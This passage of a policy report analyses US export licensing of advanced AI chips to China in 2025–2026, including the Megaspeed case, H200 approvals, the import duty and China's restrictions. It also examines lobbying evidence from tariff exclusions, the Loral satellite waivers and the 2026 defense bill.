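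Commerce maintains that it acted "strictly by the book", though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed it for not listing Megaspeed sooner. For about 17 months between NVIDIA's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the listing, no public rule required other suppliers to get a license before selling it the same chips. Commerce may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting a criminal case, but BIS could have used an "is informed" letter to require licenses without a public accusation.

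Whatever the investigators conclude, the exemption made it hard for the US government to know what was happening. Because Singapore buyers needed no license, no official had to approve the sales or ask who Megaspeed's customers were. That work fell to NVIDIA, which earned money from each sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority says Huang could not recall or did not know what checks the company had made on Megaspeed. Inspecting the premises afterward required Singapore's help, and Singapore's government says it received "limited information or assistance" from Washington when it asked for help in September 2025.

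Finding Chinese users on Megaspeed's chips would not have proved a violation either, because renting chips to them was still generally legal. Investigators had to show that the hardware itself had gone to China.

A test based on headquarters is better than one based on location, but companies can change their ownership. BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, and the *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the company had separated from 7Road, a Chinese video game business, two years earlier. Under the new rule, a Singapore buyer like Megaspeed would need a license starting with its first order, and BIS could ask about its owners and customers before any chips were shipped. A similar company that set up in a country outside the five would still not need a license to import chips unless its supplier knew of a prohibited owner, customer or use.

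## Case-by-case licenses for AI chips sold to China

Chinese buyers have no exemption like the one Megaspeed used in Singapore. Officials see the buyer, the quantity and the planned use before an advanced chip can go to China, which ought to make a specific license the safest way to let chips through. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies under such licenses, but by November China had let in only a fraction of them.

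### How officials decide an application

The exporter applies in writing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides only once the application is complete and includes supporting facts. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995, sets out the next steps. BIS has nine days to check the application and send it to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approving it, with or without conditions, or refusing it. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having consented.

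If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee, who works for Commerce, decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes by majority. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries, then to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for more information from the exporter. No department has a veto, but any member of the committee that approves validated end users can block a new buyer.

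The review policy determines which officials have to justify their position. Under a presumption of denial, officials who oppose a sale can point to the policy, while those in favor must show why the sale deserves different treatment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the result for advanced chips as "effectively barring their export". Under case-by-case review, both sides have to argue from the facts of the sale, which takes more work.

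Thousands of applications to BIS were already stalled in August 2025, according to Reuters, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. In fiscal year 2023, the agency had handled almost 38,000 applications, taking 38 days on average, and refused 2%. The H200 applications seem to have been slow too. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson saying the review and licensing process took more than half a year, at least twice the 90-day limit. Some of that time may have gone into writing the new policy.

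### From the H20 to the H200

When the US government began requiring a license to sell the H20 chip to China in April 2025, NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July, the company announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

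In August the government asked for a share of the revenue from the licensed chips. NVIDIA and its competitor AMD would hand over 15%, and President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, NVIDIA told investors that officials expected at least 15% but had published no rule requiring it.

Few sales followed. According to the *Financial Times*, Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. NVIDIA sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, describes the chip's Chinese revenue as "near zero".

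On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. An earlier plan to sell China the H20, with a smaller share for the government, had failed. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

### Why the payment became an import duty

Trade lawyers objected that the government may not sell export licenses. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application. NVIDIA and AMD's agreement to the 15% share is a weak defense of it, because they had little choice when they could not sell the chips without a license.

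The government also could not easily call its share of the revenue a fee for services. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because the tax depended on the cargo's value, and so did not match what using the port cost the government. A share of revenue has the same problem, since reviewing an order for 10,000 chips does not cost ten times as much as reviewing one for 1,000.

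For the H200, the government moved the charge to imports. A proclamation of January 14, 2026, put a 25% duty on bringing chips of roughly this class into the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The new licensing policy, which took effect the next day, offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Chips sent to China directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, the chips therefore have to enter the United States and incur the duty before they can go to China.

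The import duty is easier to defend legally than the 15% share, because the Constitution allows import duties and Congress has let the president impose them for national security. It is unusual, though, because the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, so the duty falls mainly on chips that are only passing through the country. Importers can normally recover nearly all the duty on goods they re-export, so the government raises money from these chips only by withholding that refund. A court might well treat the duty as an export tax, but the companies best placed to sue may be reluctant to do so because they are also applying for licenses.

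The duty also creates a problematic incentive because the government earns revenue from every approval, whereas in Rosendorff and Milner's model it pays to use the escape clause. The amounts were small in 2026, but a 25% duty on several hundred thousand chips would raise billions of dollars and give officials one more reason to approve them.

### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the agency evidently set the performance limit just above a product already on sale. The policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, which should prevent a repeat of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for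 China to comply with earlier export limits.

An exporter has to meet several conditions, and most of them depend on information from the seller or the buyer.

| Subject | What the exporter must show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | China and Macau receive no more than half the TPP that American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale | The ceiling rises with American sales |
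| American supply | The sale delays no American order and diverts no factory capacity from American customers | Officials must judge what a factory would otherwise have made |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | The test confirms the chip's speed but not its later use |
| Buyer | The buyer is not a military user, secures the site and screens anyone who uses the chips remotely | BIS relies on the buyer's account of its own procedures |
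| Cloud customers | A list of intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places | The customers may change |
| Trained models | Cloud users will not pass a model's parameters to undisclosed parties without permission | Copies are easy to make and hard to trace |

BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to gather all this evidence. If it does, BIS did not expect applications to contain much detail.

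The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, can get case-by-case review for a data center in Shenzhen but faces a presumption of denial for one it owns in Singapore, even though the Singapore site would be much easier for American officials to inspect.

### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a disclosure power in the export control law to publish the license records. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (Republican Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) breaks down the approved chips into 579,868 Nvidia H200s and 300,000 AMD chips.

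BIS approved about one in four of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that the agency was not approving everything "willy nilly". That is possible, but the number requested is a poor baseline. As with Huawei and SMIC, exporters may have asked for far more than they expected to sell. Some of the 2.5 million chips that were not approved may also have been awaiting a decision.

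The volume limit suggests another explanation. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data center contractor Introl, estimated that the January policy would let China buy about 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200. If that is roughly right, BIS approved nearly as many chips as the limit allowed within a few months, and it would have had to turn down most of the other requests however closely it examined them.

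There is some direct evidence that the examination was weak. According to the committee, every application from NVIDIA and AMD was rated a "low" diversion risk. Identical ratings could not help officials decide which buyers to examine more closely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

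NVIDIA's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that might install the chips in Chinese data centers. The *New York Times* found that they had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called them suspected "smuggling fronts", though he did not assert that BIS had approved sales to them. Neither company answered questions from CNBC. BIS responded that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received its refusals as well as its approvals. NVIDIA said that BIS had attached strict conditions and limited the volumes.

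Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approved buyers included four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The licenses covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they made up 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review.

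The list is limited evidence that BIS approved sales to military users. Some of the buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and the list mainly restricts business with the Defense Department. Export rules define a military user separately. But the Defense Department also reviews export licenses, so if it already suspected a buyer of helping the Chinese military, it could have objected, and appealed if the other departments disagreed.

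### What China let in

Buyers needed China's permission as well as a US license. Chinese customs effectively blocked the H200 from January 2026, according to reports that Timewell cites. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the chip. On May 11, the license records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped".

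In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). US licenses were reaching more buyers at the time, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

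Beijing then began to admit chips under its own licensing system. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent as the first recipients. Like the United States, China decided case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. That left Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

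About that many chips were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. Beijing might eventually approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

NVIDIA stopped shipping soon afterward. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data-center products to China in the quarter ending October 25. She gave no reason for the halt. Betz (2026) confirms in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that NVIDIA left such sales out of its next forecast.

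The estimate of 600,000 chips for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the machine. If NVIDIA charged about $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. The lower number fits reports that several companies received 10,000 each. Kessler's testimony makes large sales before July unlikely, and 600,000 is slightly more than all the H200s that BIS had approved by May. NVIDIA may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. About 80,000 is a more reliable estimate of how many chips Chinese buyers had bought.

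### How much computing power was at stake

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every approved chip is an H200 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Tencent's 150,000 chips would then perform

150,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second

and reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in about 20 days. They could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in less than 16 hours.

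| Group of chips | Number | Days to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to one large internet company | 10,000 | 292 |
| Alibaba's approvals | 75,000 | 39 |
| NVIDIA's licensed sales, estimated from revenue | 80,000 | 37 |
| Tencent's approvals | 150,000 | 20 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 5 |
| All approvals | 879,868 | 3 |

A real training run on 150,000 chips would probably be less efficient, and Tencent would use many of them to serve customers. But AMD's chips are rated about a third faster than the H200, so the last row slightly understates what BIS approved.

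Calculating the exempted share requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the rule. The 3.4 million that companies requested is probably too high. China's own production gives a rough lower figure, since Chinese developers bought domestic chips largely because they could not get enough American ones. Introl put the 900,000 chips at twice China's production capacity for 2026, which implies a capacity of about 450,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its main AI chip that year, each with about four-fifths of an H200's TPP, which gives a similar figure of about 480,000 H200 equivalents. The true figure may be higher because Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker.

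If the rule would have withheld between 450,000 and 3.4 million chips, the 80,000 that NVIDIA sold put the exempted share between 2% and 18%. If exporters had shipped every chip BIS approved, the share would have been at least 26%, and at the lower estimate of demand the licenses would have completely canceled the rule's effect.

Chips that can be sold without a license, and so without official review, may matter more than the licensed ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits. At list price, the orders are worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times what NVIDIA earned from licensed sales in its best reported quarter. However, the cards are much less useful for training large models, and these figures count orders rather than deliveries.

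### Whether the sales served American interests

When the policy appeared, Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers write their programs for NVIDIA's software and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to move to Huawei's chips. Every NVIDIA sale therefore makes them a little less likely to switch, and takes a customer from Huawei.

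Chinese officials offered companies the H200 for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and told them to give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. China could thus use American chips to fill the gap in its own industry while reserving much of the market for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which is close to the opposite of what Lutnick had hoped for.

Refusing to sell does not seem to have driven Chinese developers away from NVIDIA either, at least not quickly. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who had given up on American technology would not pay that. The price also suggests that official deliveries were few more because of Beijing's restrictions than because of weak demand.

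The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weaker. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" beside the size of the market, although $2.4 billion would fund a lot of engineering. NVIDIA could drop the shipments from its forecast without announcing any cut in research. If the duty applied to the full sale price, the government collected about $600 million.

Opponents of the sales worry mainly that the chips will help Chinese companies catch up in AI and help the Chinese military. The H200 was still better for training than anything China made, so each one eased a shortage. Defenders can correctly point out that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits and that few H200s had arrived. But the United States had little to do with how few arrived. BIS had approved enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP every three days, and Chinese officials decided how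 many to accept.

Beijing could still change its mind. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already been exported under an American license. The license conditions still apply, but moving the chips to an approved buyer on the mainland might not need another decision from Washington. If the reported stock is close to 600,000, Beijing could add more than a year of domestic production to the country's supply whenever it chose.

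The Commerce Department was also restricting rentals, the safer way to give Chinese companies access to the same chips. It announced its rule on renting computing power abroad three days before the committee released the license records. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This was accurate, since the H200 is not the most advanced chip, but the two policies were inconsistent. A French data center needed a license to rent 1,000 H200s to Tencent, which already had permission to own 150,000. If the aim was to keep Chinese developers using American technology, renting would have done that too, and the United States could have stopped it later.

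## How companies lobby for exemptions

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Lobbying that raised its chance of getting those licenses by one percentage point would have been worth $24 million in expected sales. If the chips helped the Chinese military, the harm would be spread across everyone the controls protect, and few of them would have enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. Secrecy adds to this imbalance because people can't oppose an application they don't know about.

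Some lobbying improves decisions, because officials often need facts that only companies have, such as whether a factory could switch to another supplier. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studies bills in Congress to suspend tariffs on materials that American manufacturers import. In its model, companies influence legislators partly by telling them how much they stand to gain or lose from a tariff, and domestic producers can object to a suspension. Officials can trust such information more when both sides have a say. Only the applicant has a say in a chip license, so the departments reviewing the application have to come up with any objections themselves.

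### Donations and tariff exclusions

The best measurements of favoritism come from trade. In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs that eventually covered about $550 billion a year of imports from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exclude a product for one year. The office was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. It decided alone, and each exclusion covered every company that imported the product.

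Importers filed 52,747 applications. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 7,015 of them, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%.

American companies cannot give their own money to federal candidates, but they can sponsor political action committees, which collect donations from employees and shareholders. The researchers matched each applicant by name to its committee, or to its parent company's, and added up what the committee gave in the 2016 election cycle. They divided donations and lobbying expenses by the company's assets and estimated how the chance of approval varied with each. They adjusted for company size, profits, industry and broad type of product.

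The table gives the main results. Each dollar amount is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, converted for a company with $10 billion in assets.

| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| $60,000 more in donations to Republicans | +3.9 |
| $17,500 more in donations to Democrats | −3.4 |
| $103,000 more spent on lobbying | +2.2 |
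| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 |
| A finished product instead of a part or material | −1.7 |

These effects are large, given that only about one application in seven succeeds. When the office announced an approval, share prices rose by an amount worth about $51 million to the median company. Raising the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points would therefore be worth about $2 million per application, and the average company filed 19 applications.

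Fotak and colleagues estimate that without the influence of money, the office would have approved 928 of the applications instead of 1,022. The net difference of 94 understates the distortion because some companies gained approvals through their donations while others lost them.

Companies made the donations at least two years before the tariffs, so they were not buying exclusions, and the companies hit hardest did not start donating to escape the tariffs. But companies that donate may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as employing better trade lawyers.

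Better lawyers should help a company whichever party it supports, so the penalty for giving to Democrats is harder to explain without favoritism. Companies that favor Democrats might import goods that deserved exclusions less, and adjusting for 17 industries and broad product classes could miss this. The donation results held up when the researchers left out either strongly Republican states or the industries that give most to Republicans. The lobbying result was weaker and lost statistical significance in several of these checks. Favoritism is the most likely explanation for the donation results, although the study cannot prove it.

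The study covers only 13% of the applications and a single administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were still obtaining data on the few exclusions the Biden administration processed.

The study's finding about products from China's priority industries is doubtful. It reports that these products were 67 percentage points less likely to be approved, and that the office "virtually never" approved them. But in its summary statistics, they make up 62% of approved applications and 35% of rejected ones, which implies an approval rate of about 23%, compared with 9% for everything else. At least one of these accounts must be wrong, so it is unclear how closely the office followed this criterion. The donation results do not depend on it, because they also appear when the researchers leave out the official criteria.

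### Unrecorded meetings about steel

The administration also put tariffs on steel and aluminum in 2018, but it handled exclusions more openly. BIS posted the requests online, and American producers could object. Fotak and colleagues studied 14,671 of these requests, about 89% of which succeeded, and found no link between donations and approvals. They attribute this to the public process and to oversight by the Commerce Department's inspector general.

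That is plausible, but the test covered only donations by companies that wanted exclusions. The American steelmakers that objected also had a lot to gain, and it was their contacts with officials that worried the inspector general.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. None had an official record of the subjects discussed. BIS had also reconsidered several granted exclusions at an objector's request, although its rules allowed no appeals. Another message from an objector led BIS to change one of its screening criteria within days, in a way that would probably increase rejections. The inspector general found no evidence that the companies seeking exclusions knew about the message or had a chance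 to respond.

None of this proves that a company got a decision it did not deserve. The inspector general wrote of the "appearance" of improper influence and found no evidence that BIS withdrew any of the exclusions it reconsidered. But without records of the meetings, BIS could not show that its decisions were fair.

A later audit found that officials had often accepted objectors' claims without enough evidence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) reviewed 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 47 of them, officials advising BIS recommended refusal even though the objector had omitted required information or answered incompletely. In 67, they did not record why they believed American producers could supply enough of the product. One company reported paying more than $40 million in tariffs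 on tinplate, the steel used for food cans, because BIS had refused its requests while an American producer's substitute was still in trials.

The agencies complained that the auditors had relied on limited and outdated data. The sample was small, and the auditors had picked 15 of the cases because they looked risky. However, recommendations based on incomplete information were slightly more common in the 100 cases they chose at random, at 43%.

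These cases show the weakness of relying on companies for technical facts. An objector knows much more than an official about how much its own plant can produce, and it gains if the official overestimates that capacity. BIS faces a similar problem when NVIDIA tells it that a sale to China will not delay American orders.

In November 2019 BIS told its staff to document and publish all communications with companies about the merits of tariff exclusion requests. This was a good rule, but it did not apply to export licenses, and the inspector general did not test whether staff followed it.

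### Waivers for satellites on Chinese rockets

President Reagan decided in 1988 to let American companies send satellites to China for launch. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, American law suspended these exports unless the president reported that a waiver was in the national interest. *China* (Kan 2003), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, lists 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998. President George H. W. Bush issued three of them, covering nine projects, and President Clinton issued 10, covering 11.

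Waivers had become routine by 1996, when Clinton issued seven, and more of them were for satellites that China itself would use. Both Clinton and George H. W. Bush granted waivers within two months of penalizing Chinese companies for missile sales to Pakistan, and in 1994 Clinton granted one while China's commercial launch company was still under those penalties.

In 1993 and 1994, industry executives including C. Michael Armstrong, who ran the satellite maker Hughes, pressed the Clinton administration to lift the missile sanctions and allow more satellite exports. Clinton waived those sanctions in November 1994. The lobbying may have influenced him, but he also had another reason, because China had promised a month earlier not to export certain missiles.

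Chinese rockets exploded in January 1995 and February 1996, destroying satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral. After the second explosion, insurers wanted outside experts to check China's explanation. Loral led a review committee that met with Chinese engineers and gave China its report before consulting the State Department about an export license. The same engineering can improve both rockets and missiles. A classified Pentagon study in 1997 reportedly concluded that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September.

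In February 1998, during the investigation, Clinton issued a waiver for Chinasat-8, a satellite that Loral was selling to China. His national security adviser had passed on a warning from the Justice Department that the waiver could have "a significant adverse impact on any prosecution" of Loral. According to press reports, Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Senator Arlen Specter later put Schwartz's donations to the party's national committee at $1.5 million.

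The Justice Department's campaign finance task force found no evidence that Schwartz had used the donations to corruptly influence Clinton's decision on the waiver, according to an internal memo that reached the press. The head of the task force thought the matter probably did not deserve an investigation. He still recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president, but the attorney general refused.

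The companies' dealings with Chinese engineers were more serious. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, and the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that the offenses were serious.

How much China's military gained is less certain. A House committee concluded unanimously that the companies had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable, and that the information would be useful for future missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed, but thought the information could improve later ones. Kan notes that China reported no failed launches from late 1996 through 2002, after several in the years before. American advice may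 have contributed to this, but Chinese engineers were also working on the problems themselves.

### The rule that followed

Congress responded in the fall of 1998 by moving the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, starting in March 1999. This put the satellites on the Munitions List, which is meant for weapons and other military goods. The law also required the president to send Congress a detailed justification with each waiver for China. The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China, but the final law left out the ban.

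Congress had a good reason to involve the State and Defense Departments more closely. In 1995 a single licensing officer at Commerce had approved the release to China of Hughes's report on the first explosion, without consulting either department. The Defense Department also failed to monitor three launches in 1995 and 1996, because its monitoring depended on State Department licenses that those satellites did not need. But the government had already started to fix this problem in late 1996, when it began requiring monitoring of satellites licensed by Commerce too.

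The 1998 law went much further than the problem required. The scandal was about China, but the stricter licensing also applied to satellites and parts for allied countries. An analysis in Law360 (2012) claimed that the controls had "drastically eroded" American manufacturers' share of the world market. That claim is hard to assess because demand for communications satellites also slumped in the early 2000s, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors. Exporters and their lawyers also had an interest in blaming the rule.

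The government's own review is better evidence that the rule was too strict. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) examined the effects of taking satellites off the Munitions List and concluded that most communications satellites and some less powerful observation satellites could move to the Commerce Department's list. *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls* (Pellerin, 2012) reports that technical experts from both departments prepared the review with help from the intelligence agencies. A Defense Department official estimated that the change would also free "hundreds of thousands" of components, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Satellite Industry Applauds DOD's Sec. 1248 Report on Satellite Export Controls*.

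The president could not make this change alone. According to the Defense Department, as quoted by FlightGlobal, space was the only category on the Munitions List over which the president had no such authority. By then the stricter rule had lasted 13 years, and manufacturers had been asking for relief for most of that time.

Clinton's waivers probably did less damage to security than the companies' unlicensed advice, which the waivers did not authorize. But his decision to help a major donor's company during a criminal investigation made the whole system easy to distrust. Congress took away discretion that later presidents could have used to correct the rule. A satellite maker that had never dealt with China or donated to a politician faced the same restrictions as Loral.

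### Chips and the 2026 defense bill

Chip companies have lobbied for individual licenses and over the rules that govern them. In 2026 the main fight in Congress was over the annual defense bill, which legislators attach other measures to because it nearly always passes. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) and *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describe three of the proposals.

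| Proposal | What it would do | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Put limits on exports of the most advanced chips into law and give Congress more oversight of licensing | NVIDIA and AMD |
| Senator Tom Cotton's bill | Require location tracking on advanced chips, and reports from exporters if chips are diverted | A trade group whose members include NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI and Google |
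| Senator Pete Ricketts's bill | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse | American industry groups and the Dutch government, on behalf of ASML |

Mills cites a September 29 Politico report that NVIDIA and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. The companies wanted the administration to persuade legislators to remove or soften the chip provisions. A week earlier, the heads of both companies had attended a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

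The companies publicly argue that broad limits make China develop its own chips faster and make American companies lose a large market. Recent experience only partly supports this. Bernstein expected NVIDIA's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50%. But BIS had approved about 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers by May, so the rest of the fall depended heavily on Beijing's decision to favor domestic chips.

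Before the October quarter, NVIDIA was also playing down its sales to China. It had said its H200 licenses attracted little interest, and reported that H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the second quarter. The $2.4 billion came the next quarter. Playing down the sales was somewhat at odds with the argument that China was too important a market to lose, although NVIDIA may have hoped that Beijing would let in more chips.

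The trade group argues that location tracking would make foreign customers stop trusting American products. In a letter to congressional leaders, it warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would do harm. Some customers would surely dislike owning chips that report their location, and Chinese competitors would quickly point this out. But the same objection applies to almost any export control. Tracking might make broad exemptions easier to defend, since officials investigating a buyer like Megaspeed could check where its chips had gone.

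Not every AI company sided with the chipmakers. Roll Call, citing Axios, describes Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills. Anthropic had also lobbied for stricter rules in 2025, when it publicly supported the AI Diffusion Rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it. The same year, Microsoft backed a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and NVIDIA opposed it.

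These companies also have commercial interests. Anthropic and Microsoft both need large numbers of chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the same ones. Their arguments about security may still be right, as may NVIDIA's argument about Chinese competition. Officials who hear from both sides have a better chance of noticing what each leaves out.

Much of the pressure for stricter rules came from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the tracking bill 42 to 0. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked President Trump to confirm that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang would not take part in negotiations during Xi's visit. The White House replied that Democrats had let important technology flow abroad under President Biden.

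### What the chip records can establish

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter, along with the subjects they lobbied on and the agencies they lobbied. The reports do not divide the total among the subjects or name the officials contacted. NVIDIA's and AMD's totals therefore cannot show how much either company spent on a particular license, or whether the spending affected the outcome.

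Researchers also cannot repeat the tariff study for chips. That study compared thousands of decisions on applicants with different political ties, but NVIDIA and AMD made nearly all the chips that BIS approved for China. If BIS treats both generously, the reason could be lobbying, the government's share of the revenue or a sincere belief that the sales help the United States. Huang's access to Trump is well documented, but its effect on the H200 decision is an inference from the timing and the result.

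Other evidence could narrow the possibilities. Meeting notes would show whether officials changed a condition after a company complained about it, as the inspector general found with steel. The departments' written recommendations would show whether senior officials overruled specialists who opposed a sale.

NVIDIA could benefit from such records too. Senators already accuse it of shaping export policy for its own profit, and such an accusation can change the law without proof of corruption, as it did in Loral's case. If Congress responded by setting a TPP limit in statute, it would have to pass another law for every later adjustment, and chips improve much faster than satellites did.

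## Who can see, review and reverse an exemption

American law keeps most chip license records secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications, its decisions on them and the licenses it issues, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The clause also exempts these records from the Freedom of Information Act, which journalists and researchers normally use to get government documents.

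### What the secrecy clause protects

The clause exists mainly to protect trade secrets, because a competitor could use the details in an application to go after the same customer. Companies may also tell officials more if they know the information will stay private. These are good reasons to hide an order before the sale closes, but much weaker reasons to hide whether BIS approved it. The clause covers both the order and the decision, with no time limit.

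The confidentiality rule does not let Commerce withhold anything from Congress or GAO. The chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls can ask for any license record. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

Brian Mast relied on the act when he released the records of 879,868 approved chips in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. It attributes the release to the chairman's own authority and does not mention a committee vote. The committee had released the Huawei and SMIC figures in 2021. In both cases the public learned of the approvals about six months after the last one, by which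 time exporters could have shipped everything. Mast is a Republican and the records embarrassed a Republican administration, so the power can work even when one party controls both branches, although nothing required him to use it.

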